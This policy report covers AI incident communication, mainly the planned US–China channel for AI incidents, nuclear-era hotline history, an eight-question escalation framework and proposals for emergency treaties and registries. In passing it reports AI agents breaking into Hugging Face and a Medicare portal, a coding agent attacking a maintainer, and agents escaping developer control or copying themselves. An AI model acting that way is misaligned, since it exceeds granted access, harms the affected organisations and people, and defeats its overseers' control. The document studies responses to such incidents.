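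Even when Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Each side evidently still wanted to prevent the other from mistaking a test for an attack.

The centres also show that governments can put a modest channel to new uses. In June 2013, the two governments agreed to use them for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016, the Obama administration used them to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The message arrived because the staff and equipment were already in place, but Russia continued to deny any interference.

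### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998. The next year, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington said was a mistake, and President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for a week.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed at a Chinese base without permission. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, spent hours calling Chinese officials who didn't answer. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

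The US and Chinese defence ministries opened their own hotline in 2008. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that when Americans had tried a hotline to China, it rang for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

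China specialists often give two reasons for China's silence on crisis lines. First, Chinese officers can't say anything of substance until the party leadership has settled its position, so nobody who answers an early call has the authority to talk. Second, Chinese officials object that crisis lines make American patrols near their coast safer, and therefore more frequent. Allowing officers to confirm receipt and pass on basic facts would help with the first problem, but it wouldn't persuade officials who think the lines serve only the Americans.

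Some calls have gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Milley was offering reassurance that China wanted, while Prueher and Austin were calling about incidents in which China had a grievance. China may be more willing to take calls that offer reassurance, though there are too few cases to be sure. This matters for AI because a warning about one's own model is closer to Milley's calls than to Austin's.

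Regular meetings have been fragile too. Since 1998, the two militaries have held talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. China called off the talks in August 2022 over a dispute unrelated to safety at sea, a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. They resumed only in April 2024. While they were suspended, the balloon affair took place and the Pentagon recorded far more dangerous approaches by Chinese aircraft than before.

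These channels are now active again. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, the maritime group met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But a memorandum on preventing accidents between the two militaries, disclosed by China after the September summit, remains unfinished. China isn't always the side that causes delays, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress on the memorandum to differing views inside the American government.

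### Nine weeks of AI diplomacy

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023, and US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular meetings followed. The next attempt came under Donald Trump. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that the two governments planned official talks. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by the time the two sides met.

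Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also leads the trade talks with China, handled the American side. In September, he proposed a channel for AI incidents to his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng. They met in New York on 20 September and discussed trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

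Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House announced the channel on Friday 25 September (CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*), and China published its own account the next day. The announcement came only five days after the talks in New York, but the agreement at that point consisted of one sentence.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and he expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release.

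Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials from the two countries had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December, and it isn't publicly clear whether the session took place that day.

By 27 November, 63 days had passed since the announcement. The Soviet and American teleprinters were working 71 days after the two governments signed the 1963 hotline agreement, but that agreement described the line in detail, including the spare parts. No comparable text is public for the AI channel.

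### One agreement in two texts

The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House fact sheet. The Chinese wording is a translation from Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | Established, to exchange views on risks and benefits | Agreed, to exchange views on risks and benefits |
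| Next session | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | The countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The two sides agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |

The texts agree on nearly everything of substance, largely because they contain so little. Both describe a channel that the countries will create but that does not yet exist. Neither text requires anyone to report anything or defines "incident".

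The US and China use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House presented the term as one the two leaders had agreed on. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept its own term. The difference is mostly harmless because the US government uses the new term for all AI. However, a later official could take the term literally and argue that the channel doesn't cover an incident with an ordinary model. A shared definition of "incident" would remove that risk, even if the names still differed.

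The leaders' aims differ more than the texts do. After the summit, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and would not slow down, and told reporters he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). An AI incident channel can't work unless the United States shares some information, even if only that an American model has misbehaved.

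### What the governments have not explained

Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao noted in *中美启动“超级智能”对话*, after the summit, that neither side had said how the channel would work or what it would cover. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

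| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bessent's phrase "serious incidents" | What counts as serious, and whether suspicion is enough |
| Staffing | Bessent and He lead the dialogue | Which offices send and receive alerts, and whether they are open at night |
| Reply time | Nothing | Whether the receiver must confirm an alert or answer questions |
| Company reporting | Each country's existing laws | How a company's warning would reach the channel |
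| Sensitive information | Trump's reluctance to share technology | What an alert contains, who may read it and how they may use it |
| Exercises | Nothing | Whether anyone will test the line |

Some of this may exist but not be public. Governments often keep the details of crisis lines secret, and publishing a duty telephone number would attract hoax calls. But the trigger and the reporting duty can't stay secret for long, because companies have to know about them.

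The Chinese side, at least, seems to have considered the gaps. Before the November session, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, wrote that the September talks had been short of time and that the next round should deal with concrete problems. Its list, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, includes which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what should happen if a side fails to report. The last item goes further than the 1986 nuclear convention, which has no penalty for failing to report.

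### Which incidents would set off an alert

Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Voice of America that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

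If an American agent entered a Chinese statistics portal and opened some files, as one did in Australia, it would probably meet Triolo's condition but not Chan's. Chan's version would spare both governments embarrassment over small incidents, but it would also leave the line unused for months or years at a time, which is how calls on the line between the American and Chinese defence ministries came to go unanswered. Triolo's version would produce traffic similar to that of the risk reduction centres. OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so there would be many small cases to practise on.

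Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. In the first hours, officials may not know which kind they are facing. Richardson, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted in Lianhe Zaobao, thinks this is the hard part, because it is often impossible to tell quickly whether a state, an individual or an accident is behind an incident. Requiring officials to establish intent before they alert the other side would therefore delay alerts that might prevent a mistaken retaliation. Sisson's division is probably more useful after the first alert, when each side has to decide who handles the case. She says that an incident touching nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both leaders quickly. That requires a tested connection between the technicians on duty and the president's office,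 which the Americans had to improvise in 1967.

All of these triggers depend on companies reporting incidents. Triolo argues that each country needs domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments can agree on when to tell each other. American companies still report to the federal government largely by choice. If a company waited 29 days to report an incident, as OpenAI did over the Medicare breach, the US government would have nothing to tell China in the meantime. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within about an hour, but the rule mainly covers organisations whose networks fail, not the developer of the model that caused the failure.

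Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the institutes that already test AI models. Treasury officials and a vice premier's trade team can negotiate a channel, but they would struggle to interpret an AI agent's logs during an overnight emergency.

How to handle sensitive information may be the hardest unsettled point. To be useful, a warning has to include roughly what the agent did and which flaw it used. The receiving government could fix that flaw, or keep it secret and use it against others. It would also learn what the sender's models can do and where their safeguards fail. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability depends on how well such information is protected. The first message could be much shorter than a full report, giving only the affected systems, the time, the addresses the agent is using and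 a statement that the sender is trying to stop it. That would let defenders start work while revealing little about the model. If the victim couldn't find the flaw alone, the sender would have to disclose it later.

### The Shenzhen understanding on human control

After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that nobody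 has explained what counts as involvement. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation once, or that a commander has to confirm every strike. Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer agreement in 2024 that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

The understanding still matters for a hotline, because a message can stop an attack only if a person reads it before a machine acts. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations. If both militaries shorten their decisions to minutes, a two-hour wait for an interpreter will make the channel useless, even if people still make those decisions.

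### Whether the channel will grow or go unanswered

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. They say the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. The history of the risk reduction centres supports their argument. The centres at first disappointed the senators who had proposed them, but 25 years later they were carrying cyber warnings, which their founders had not imagined.

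On this view, the AI channel's limited scope is an advantage. Governments could start with an exchange that commits them to little and add duties once the staff know each other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each side sees the risks, and Sisson thinks that governments could build on even a modest agreement. In Beijing, Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at a state-linked institute, also wants early warnings, incident notification and red lines for the most dangerous conduct (*華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, on the Hong Kong site HK01).

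The dialogue has also continued despite some friction. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, but the leaders still met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent praised the understanding on military AI in the same interview in which he alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, is more doubtful that cooperation will grow. He said after the summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States leads, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each step towards cooperation looks to someone like giving away an advantage. McGuire still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. But his argument gives reason to expect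 little more than such talks, and the dialogue that began in Geneva in 2024 fell short of even that.

Placing the channel within the trade mechanism creates another risk. The mechanism gives the channel two leaders who meet often and have direct access to their presidents, but the two countries also use trade talks to bargain and retaliate. In September they extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. If the truce collapses, suspending the AI dialogue would be an easy way to show displeasure, as suspending the maritime talks was in 2022. A separate office with its own staff, like a risk reduction centre, could keep answering even if the trade ministers stopped speaking to each other.

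"Unanswered" also covers two failures: a call that gets no reply and a call that is never made. In 2001 and 2023, the Americans called and China didn't respond. With AI, the second failure is more likely, because the government that knows most is the one whose company is at fault. That government has good reason to warn the other side when an accident might be mistaken for an attack, as Johnson did in 1967. It has far less reason when an AI agent has copied some files and the victim hasn't noticed. The channel therefore seems most likely to be used in the rare incident that looks like an act of war, and least likely to be used in the ordinary breaches that would give both governments practice with it.

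Even a sincere call might not convince anyone, because a state that had launched a deliberate attack could also use the channel to call it an accident and gain a few hours. In 1967, Soviet warships following the American fleet could check roughly where its aircraft were heading, but a Chinese official told that an agent has escaped from an American laboratory can't see into the laboratory's servers. An alert would be more credible if it included something the victim could check at once, such as the agent's addresses or the time when the sender would cut off its access.

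The pessimists have the better evidence about US–China hotlines, though the optimists' evidence is stronger on what makes any hotline last. Fairly small signs would shift the balance, such as monthly test messages, a named duty office in each capital, or an alert about an incident too minor to make the news. These would be much better evidence of whether anyone will answer a call than a grand statement at the next summit.

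### Everyone else

In 1962, Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, without telling the Turkish government. Direct lines between great powers let them settle disputes quickly, sometimes without consulting the other countries affected. France and Britain responded by arranging their own links to Moscow in 1966 and 1967.

The US–China channel links the home countries of most of the leading AI companies, so it could carry a warning about many of the models that might cause an emergency. But most of the places where harm could occur are in other countries, and neither published text requires the two governments to tell anyone else what they learn. In the five-country example, the channel would reach at most two of the affected governments. Australia would have learned about the Medicare portal through it only if the United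 States had chosen to pass the news on.

In a severe case, Washington would probably warn its close allies and Beijing its partners. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. Two separate warning networks could develop, each circulating its own account of the same incident. Countries close to neither power would rely on the news or on companies that chose to contact them.

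The United States and China, the two governments best placed to give an early warning, have so far promised to warn only each other. Copying their channel for every pair of countries would soon become unmanageable. The 22 governments that signed the September statement on AI oversight would need 231 lines to connect every pair, but only one each to connect to a shared centre. The IAEA works this way for nuclear accidents, and it passes a warning to every member, including those the responsible state would prefer not to contact. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a voice in the AI talks, though China would presumably like to choose the forum.

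## Proposals for AI emergency arrangements agreed in advance

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but haven't said publicly which incidents it will cover. Several researchers have tried to settle such questions in advance, with proposals on when to raise an international alarm, who may then act, and what agreements states could sign after the worst has passed. The main proposals appeared in the months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that summer's incidents are a fair test of them.

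### Eight questions in a fixed order

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* contains the most detailed proposal for a trigger. It considers 27 possible criteria and keeps eight. It leaves out the attacker's intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours and don't need it to decide whether to tell other countries about the incident. An assessor at a company or a public body goes through the criteria as a series of questions and stops at the first one that gives a result.

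| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue | Discard, unless the evidence is too weak to tell |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? (The framework excludes no field, not even the military.) | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Has an AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone copied out a dangerous model's weights, or does the developer lack confirmed control? | Escalate | Continue |
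| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with another recent one? | Assess them together | Assess it alone |
| 5 | Has harm of a recognised type reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Has the incident harmed people in two or more countries, or is the harm still spreading across borders? | Escalate, or alert if the spread is reversible and needs no action abroad | Continue |
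| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that could cause severe harm elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

For question 4, the assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with the same technical cause, such as a shared model or dataset. The period is 60 days for similar uses, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for similar behaviour in unrelated models. The periods differ because a fault in shared software shows up faster than similar misbehaviour across rival companies' models.

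For Question 7, the assessor judges in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether technicians can restore the system, and whether society can recover. For each stage, the assessor estimates D, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. If the developer can't regain control, D is 1 for that stage and every later stage. The paper's formula for the overall loss is (C × N × D) + Cr, where C is the cost per victim, N is the number of victims and Cr is the cost of reaching a new normal state.

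Suppose, for illustration, that an incident costs each of 200 hospitals $1 million and that settling into a new way of working costs $5 million. If D is 0.1, the loss is $25 million, and if D is 0.6, it is $125 million. On the first day nobody knows which value is right, so the assessor uses the highest one that the early reports allow. The designers base this rule on the work of the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open has value when damage may be permanent and better information is coming. The argument is sound for an alarm, which officials can withdraw. It is much less helpful for a decision to shut down a model that hospitals use, because the shutdown could also do permanent damage.

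### The ten test cases

The designers tried the framework on ten documented incidents and varied the details to see when the result changed.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
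| Russian military intelligence funded fake news articles written with AI | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database with 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard |
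| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Two of the discarded cases fit the rules badly. The designers used the targeting case to test an exclusion for military systems, but question 2 contains no such exclusion. In the ricin case, AI's role was unknown, and under the instructions for question 1, assessors should keep such a case open while they look for more evidence. The designers admit that other assessors might judge some cases differently. A useful test would have people new to the framework apply it under time pressure.

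The ChatGPT case raises a different problem because the distress of hundreds of thousands of people, though plainly serious, had no starting moment, and it is hard to say what a duty officer in another country should do when alerted to it. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the work for a general audience, Gomez and Machado suggest that experts first define an acceptable baseline for such continuing harms. A sharp rise above that baseline would then trigger an alert. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how many users in crisis is acceptable, and AI companies hold most of the data.

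### The Medicare breach as an eleventh case

An OpenAI agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal happened too late to be included in the test set. Only some of the questions about it can be answered from the public record.

| | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | OpenAI says its agent did it |
| 2 | Yes | The framework excludes no field |
| 3 | Too little is public | Nobody has shown whether OpenAI could have stopped the agent during the run |
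| 4 | Too little is public | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 22 days later, but the two break-ins may not share a cause |
| 5 | Probably not | The agency rated the impact as low, though the contents of the files aren't public |
| 6 | No, if assessed alone | The known harm was in Australia, and the agent kept no access |
| 7 | Probably not | This also depends on what the files contained |
| 8 | Too little is public | Nobody outside knows how close the agent came to patient records |

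Assessed alone, the Medicare breach leads to an alert if the agent came close to patient records, and otherwise to neither an alert nor an escalation. If the assessor groups it with the Hugging Face attack and still treats them as a group at question 6, the result is an escalation because the group has victims in two countries.

Question 3 could also lead to an escalation, because a developer that hasn't noticed what its agent is doing arguably lacks a "confirmed ability" to stop it. On that reading, almost any unnoticed misstep by an agent counts as a loss of control, and under it OpenAI, which has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents, would have sent out many international alarms. The designers probably meant something narrower. Adding that the developer must have tried and failed to stop the system, or have no means of trying, would remove the ambiguity.

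No single office could have completed the table, because OpenAI had the agent's logs, Services Australia knew what was in the files, and the other companies and agencies held any evidence of a pattern. Nobody could have started it before 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the breach, but an alert that day would have reached Australia 29 days before OpenAI's email did.

### What current rules would miss

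*Designing escalation criteria* also compares the eight questions with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Under both laws, a company mostly has to report an incident only after it has caused harm, and under SB 53 this is true even of stolen model weights. A company that discovers such a theft usually can't see what the thieves do next, so it may learn of the harm from the news, if at all.

Both laws also treat incidents mainly one at a time. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Five separate incidents that each did $300 million of damage would not meet that definition, even though the damage totaled $1.5 billion. EU rules for banks are stricter, because a bank must add up computer failures that have the same cause and occur within six months.

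Another weakness in the AI Act's wording is that one of its categories is an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. An engineer on a night shift can't determine whether that has happened, since it can take a court months of argument to decide. The designers want regulators to agree beforehand on measurable substitutes, such as a set number of people whose private data an AI system has exposed. Neither law requires the reporting of near misses, which airlines and chemical plants have long studied.

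Legislators had some reason to use strict definitions. A company that breaks a reporting law can be fined, so the law has to define fairly exactly when the duty applies. The trigger for alerting other governments can be looser, because a mistaken alert does much less harm than a mistaken fine. The AI Act and SB 53 could therefore keep their definitions for penalties, while a separate, broader trigger governs alerts.

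### Treaties in a drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House focus more on what happens after a crisis. They want states to draft treaties in advance and keep them ready until political opinion shifts. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A full American-led draft had existed for years before governments were willing to adopt it.

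An AI treaty prepared in advance would need a fixed core that sets out its scope, the main obligations and how states will check compliance. The rest would be modules that governments could adopt separately, such as one on AI-assisted biological weapons after one crisis and one on financial markets after another. Existing bodies would enforce the treaty where possible. States would also agree on red lines, meaning risks they have declared unacceptable, and crossing one would activate a protocol such as a duty to report.

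The fixed core requires states to agree on obligations, language and compliance, which is most of what negotiating a treaty involves. Wilkinson and colleagues think the politics of AI make such agreement close to impossible, but they argue that a draft commits nobody, so diplomats can explore positions without spending money or giving up sovereignty. The guidelines that the IAEA's experts wrote before Chernobyl support this argument, since governments ignored them at first and then based two conventions on them within months after the accident. But the experts wrote those guidelines without states first aligning on them. An AI draft by a small group of lawyers and engineers, with rival versions of the disputed clauses, might be nearly as useful and much easier to produce.

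Wilkinson and colleagues also propose several tools for use during an emergency. They present the tools and the treaties as one package, although a government would need them at different times.

| Proposal | Use during the emergency | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Back-channels between officials | Warn, and clear up misunderstandings | Explore terms in private |
| Crisis mandates for national AI security institutes | Diagnose the fault and advise ministers | Examine what went wrong |
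| National emergency powers | Demand data and restrict a service for a time | None, unless lawmakers renew them |
| Circuit breakers and kill switches | Stop a model or a dangerous output | Show that a restriction can work |
| Teams of experts from allied countries | Help the affected government | Build shared monitoring |
| Draft treaties and modules | Very little | Shorten the negotiations |

The last row differs from the paper, which says that ready-made texts would help states act quickly in the emergency. The nuclear conventions still took five months, even though drafts were available. A draft can save weeks of writing, but no one can make a company close an account on the first night unless states have already given them the power to order it.

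The term "circuit breaker" has two meanings in these proposals. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a technique that interrupts a model when it starts to produce a dangerous output, such as the missing step in making a weapon. Elsewhere, the term means a rule that halts a whole system when a measurement passes a limit, like the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices collapse. The technique might stop a user from getting a recipe for a toxin, but only the rule would stop a swarm of agents whose outputs each look harmless.

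### Plans that nobody has tested

In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met privately in London for an afternoon to discuss serious AI incidents, as part of the Athens Roundtable conference. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports ideas that had notable, though not necessarily unanimous, support there. One of the designers of the eight questions came from The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, so its report isn't fully independent support for those questions.

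The participants' complaint about response plans still applies. Many organisations have a plan for AI incidents but have never tested it, and staff may have forgotten their training or learned a procedure that newer models have made obsolete. A drill at Services Australia, for example, would presumably have revealed that nobody read the inbox at night. The Future Society recommends that developers and major users prove they can respond to incidents before they release a high-risk system. It also recommends emergency powers with explicit thresholds for using them, named leaders and regular drills.

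Wilkinson and colleagues at The Future Society want the national institutes that test AI models to have formal roles in a crisis, because the institutes have experts and working relationships with the companies. Chatham House's London participants warned that companies give the institutes early access to models voluntarily and might stop if the institutes began to enforce rules. As with computer response teams, the answer may be for the institute to diagnose the problem and a regulator to give the orders. This arrangement would still need practice, because a company may become careful about what it shows the institute if it knows the findings go straight to a regulator.

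The article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* calls for an AI emergency playbook, which is more modest than a treaty and could probably be written sooner. It would set out whom each official should call, what to ask an AI company for and who can approve the next step. A playbook can't create legal powers, but it could list existing ones that officials often don't think of using when an emergency happens at night.

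### A register of if-then plans

Mengesha argues that AI companies and governments don't know what the others would do in a crisis. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, power grid operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would then compare the plans.

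In an invented example, an AI agent spreads malware from a stolen account. The AI company plans to close the account once a government confirms the attack. The government plans to confirm the attack once the company shares its logs, and the cloud provider plans to preserve the logs once the police ask. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave everyone waiting. Comparing the plans in a registry could reveal this kind of fault in an afternoon, when it would otherwise appear during an emergency.

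To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that companies with good plans get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They might also post a bond and lose it if they fail to act when their own trigger is met, but this could give them a reason to set the trigger high or word it vaguely. The panel would have to reject such filings, and Mengesha accepts that companies or ambitious bureaucrats might capture the panel. He also worries that organisations will file plans they can't carry out, or treat filing as preparation enough.

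The smallest useful version of such an arrangement needs only some scenarios, regular exercises, a few willing organisations and a body to review the plans. One country could start it without asking any other.

### How the United Nations lost its Emergency Platform

Governments have considered a general emergency arrangement and declined most of it. In March 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", meaning crises that affect many countries and several parts of life at once. His examples included pandemics, breakdowns in trade or finance and large-scale disruption in cyberspace, so a severe AI emergency could have qualified.

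The Platform would have been a set of procedures, without a permanent staff or building. Guterres asked the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene it. The Secretary-General would have consulted the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, affected countries and regional organisations, but would not have needed a new vote. Governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others would then have met and made specific commitments for a limited period, which the Secretary-General could have extended. The Platform could not have given orders to a state. Its main effect would have been to bring the right people together faster.

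Early drafts of the Pact for the Future, which leaders adopted at a UN summit on 22 September 2024, still called for protocols for emergency platforms, but the final text does not. Action 54 upholds the Secretary-General's existing role in bringing states together and asks him to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". The final text therefore leaves out the standing authority, which was the part of the proposal that would have saved the most time.

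Many developing countries resisted the proposal because they feared that an official in New York could declare a crisis on their territory and invite outsiders to manage it. Some governments saw it as a rival to the Security Council or to agencies such as WHO. Another concern was that the phrase "complex global shock" could cover almost anything. The Pact states that armed conflict alone is not such a shock. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 against considering it, but by then negotiators had added many assurances about sovereignty to the section on shocks.

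The critics had a point about overlap, since a pandemic would have triggered both the Platform and WHO's own procedures. Their sovereignty objection was weaker, because the Platform could only convene and coordinate. WHO's head has had a broader power since 2005 and can declare an emergency even if the affected state objects. States granted that power for public health, a field they knew, under criteria they had negotiated. They would probably accept an emergency power for AI more readily if it were equally specific.

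### Objections to arranging things in advance

The fate of the Platform supports the most basic objection, which is that the politics blocking treaties also block preparation for them. Mengesha concedes that a global arrangement is unrealistic for now, and recommends starting within countries, between pairs of allies or among companies, with procedures that others can join later. This is a good reply for contact points, exercises and draft texts, because none of them takes a decision away from a government. It doesn't work for standing authority, because governments guard that most closely, and without it the delay in making decisions remains.

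Partial arrangements can also leave out the country that matters. A registry with only Britain and Canada in it would do little about a model run in California or Hangzhou. The two governments could still use it to learn what they would ask of each other, and perhaps of an American company with offices in both countries, which they don't know now.

A usable trigger doesn't have to cover every case, though another objection is that nobody can define one. Even a careful definition can leave a lot of room for dispute, as the Medicare case shows. WHO's rules combine a short list of diseases that states must always report with four questions for everything else, and question 3 of the AI framework is a similar short list. States could begin with two or three events that are easy to recognise, such as the theft of model weights or a developer's failed attempt to shut down an agent, and negotiate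 the rest later.

A broad trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose companies examine 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which five are real emergencies, and a trigger catches four of the five but also wrongly goes off for 5 percent of the other events. It will go off about 54 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. That would be acceptable if each alarm took up an hour of a duty officer's time, but intolerable if each one suspended a model that hospitals use, and people would soon stop obeying the alarms. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever real emergencies are rare. This is a strong reason to separate alerts from orders, and the AI framework at least separates alerts from escalation.

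Governments also misuse emergency powers. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency and within weeks put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest ahead of a UN climate conference. The emergency lasted nearly two years, and parliament then wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. A government with the power to restrict AI services could use it against a chatbot that criticises the president or a foreign company that competes with a domestic one.

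Wilkinson and colleagues propose judicial limits, public scrutiny and transparency for such powers. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that officials should cite a specific risk to justify secrecy and submit the decision to later review. These safeguards help but aren't enough on their own, since France had courts and a parliament too. A power that expires after a few days and covers only a named model or account would be harder to abuse. Such limits may also persuade the states that feared the Emergency Platform to agree.

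Plans agreed in advance may prepare governments for the wrong emergency. Britain's detailed pandemic plan was for influenza, and the official inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An AI playbook written in 2026 would probably feature agents that break into servers, since those are the incidents people remember, and it might be of little use if a model gave thousands of doctors the same wrong dose. Mengesha wants planners to test a plan against many possible futures and keep the parts that work in most of them. Contact lists and preserved logs would pass that test, but instructions for one type of attack would not. South Korea's experience with MERS suggests that even preparation for the last crisis can help if the next one is fairly similar.

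Finally, an AI incident may be over before any official has read the first message. In the five-country example, an agent spread for a whole day, but agents that copy themselves could do most of their damage in minutes. Unlike international procedures, automatic limits inside the company's own systems can prevent that. The Future Society recommends such limits, citing stock exchanges that halt trading when prices fall too far. But after China introduced such a mechanism with a low threshold at the start of January 2016, investors sold so fast on 7 January, fearing they would soon be unable to, that the market closed for the day within half an hour. The authorities suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days. An AI company's users, or its agents, might also rush to finish their tasks if they could see a shutdown coming.

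### What can be automatic

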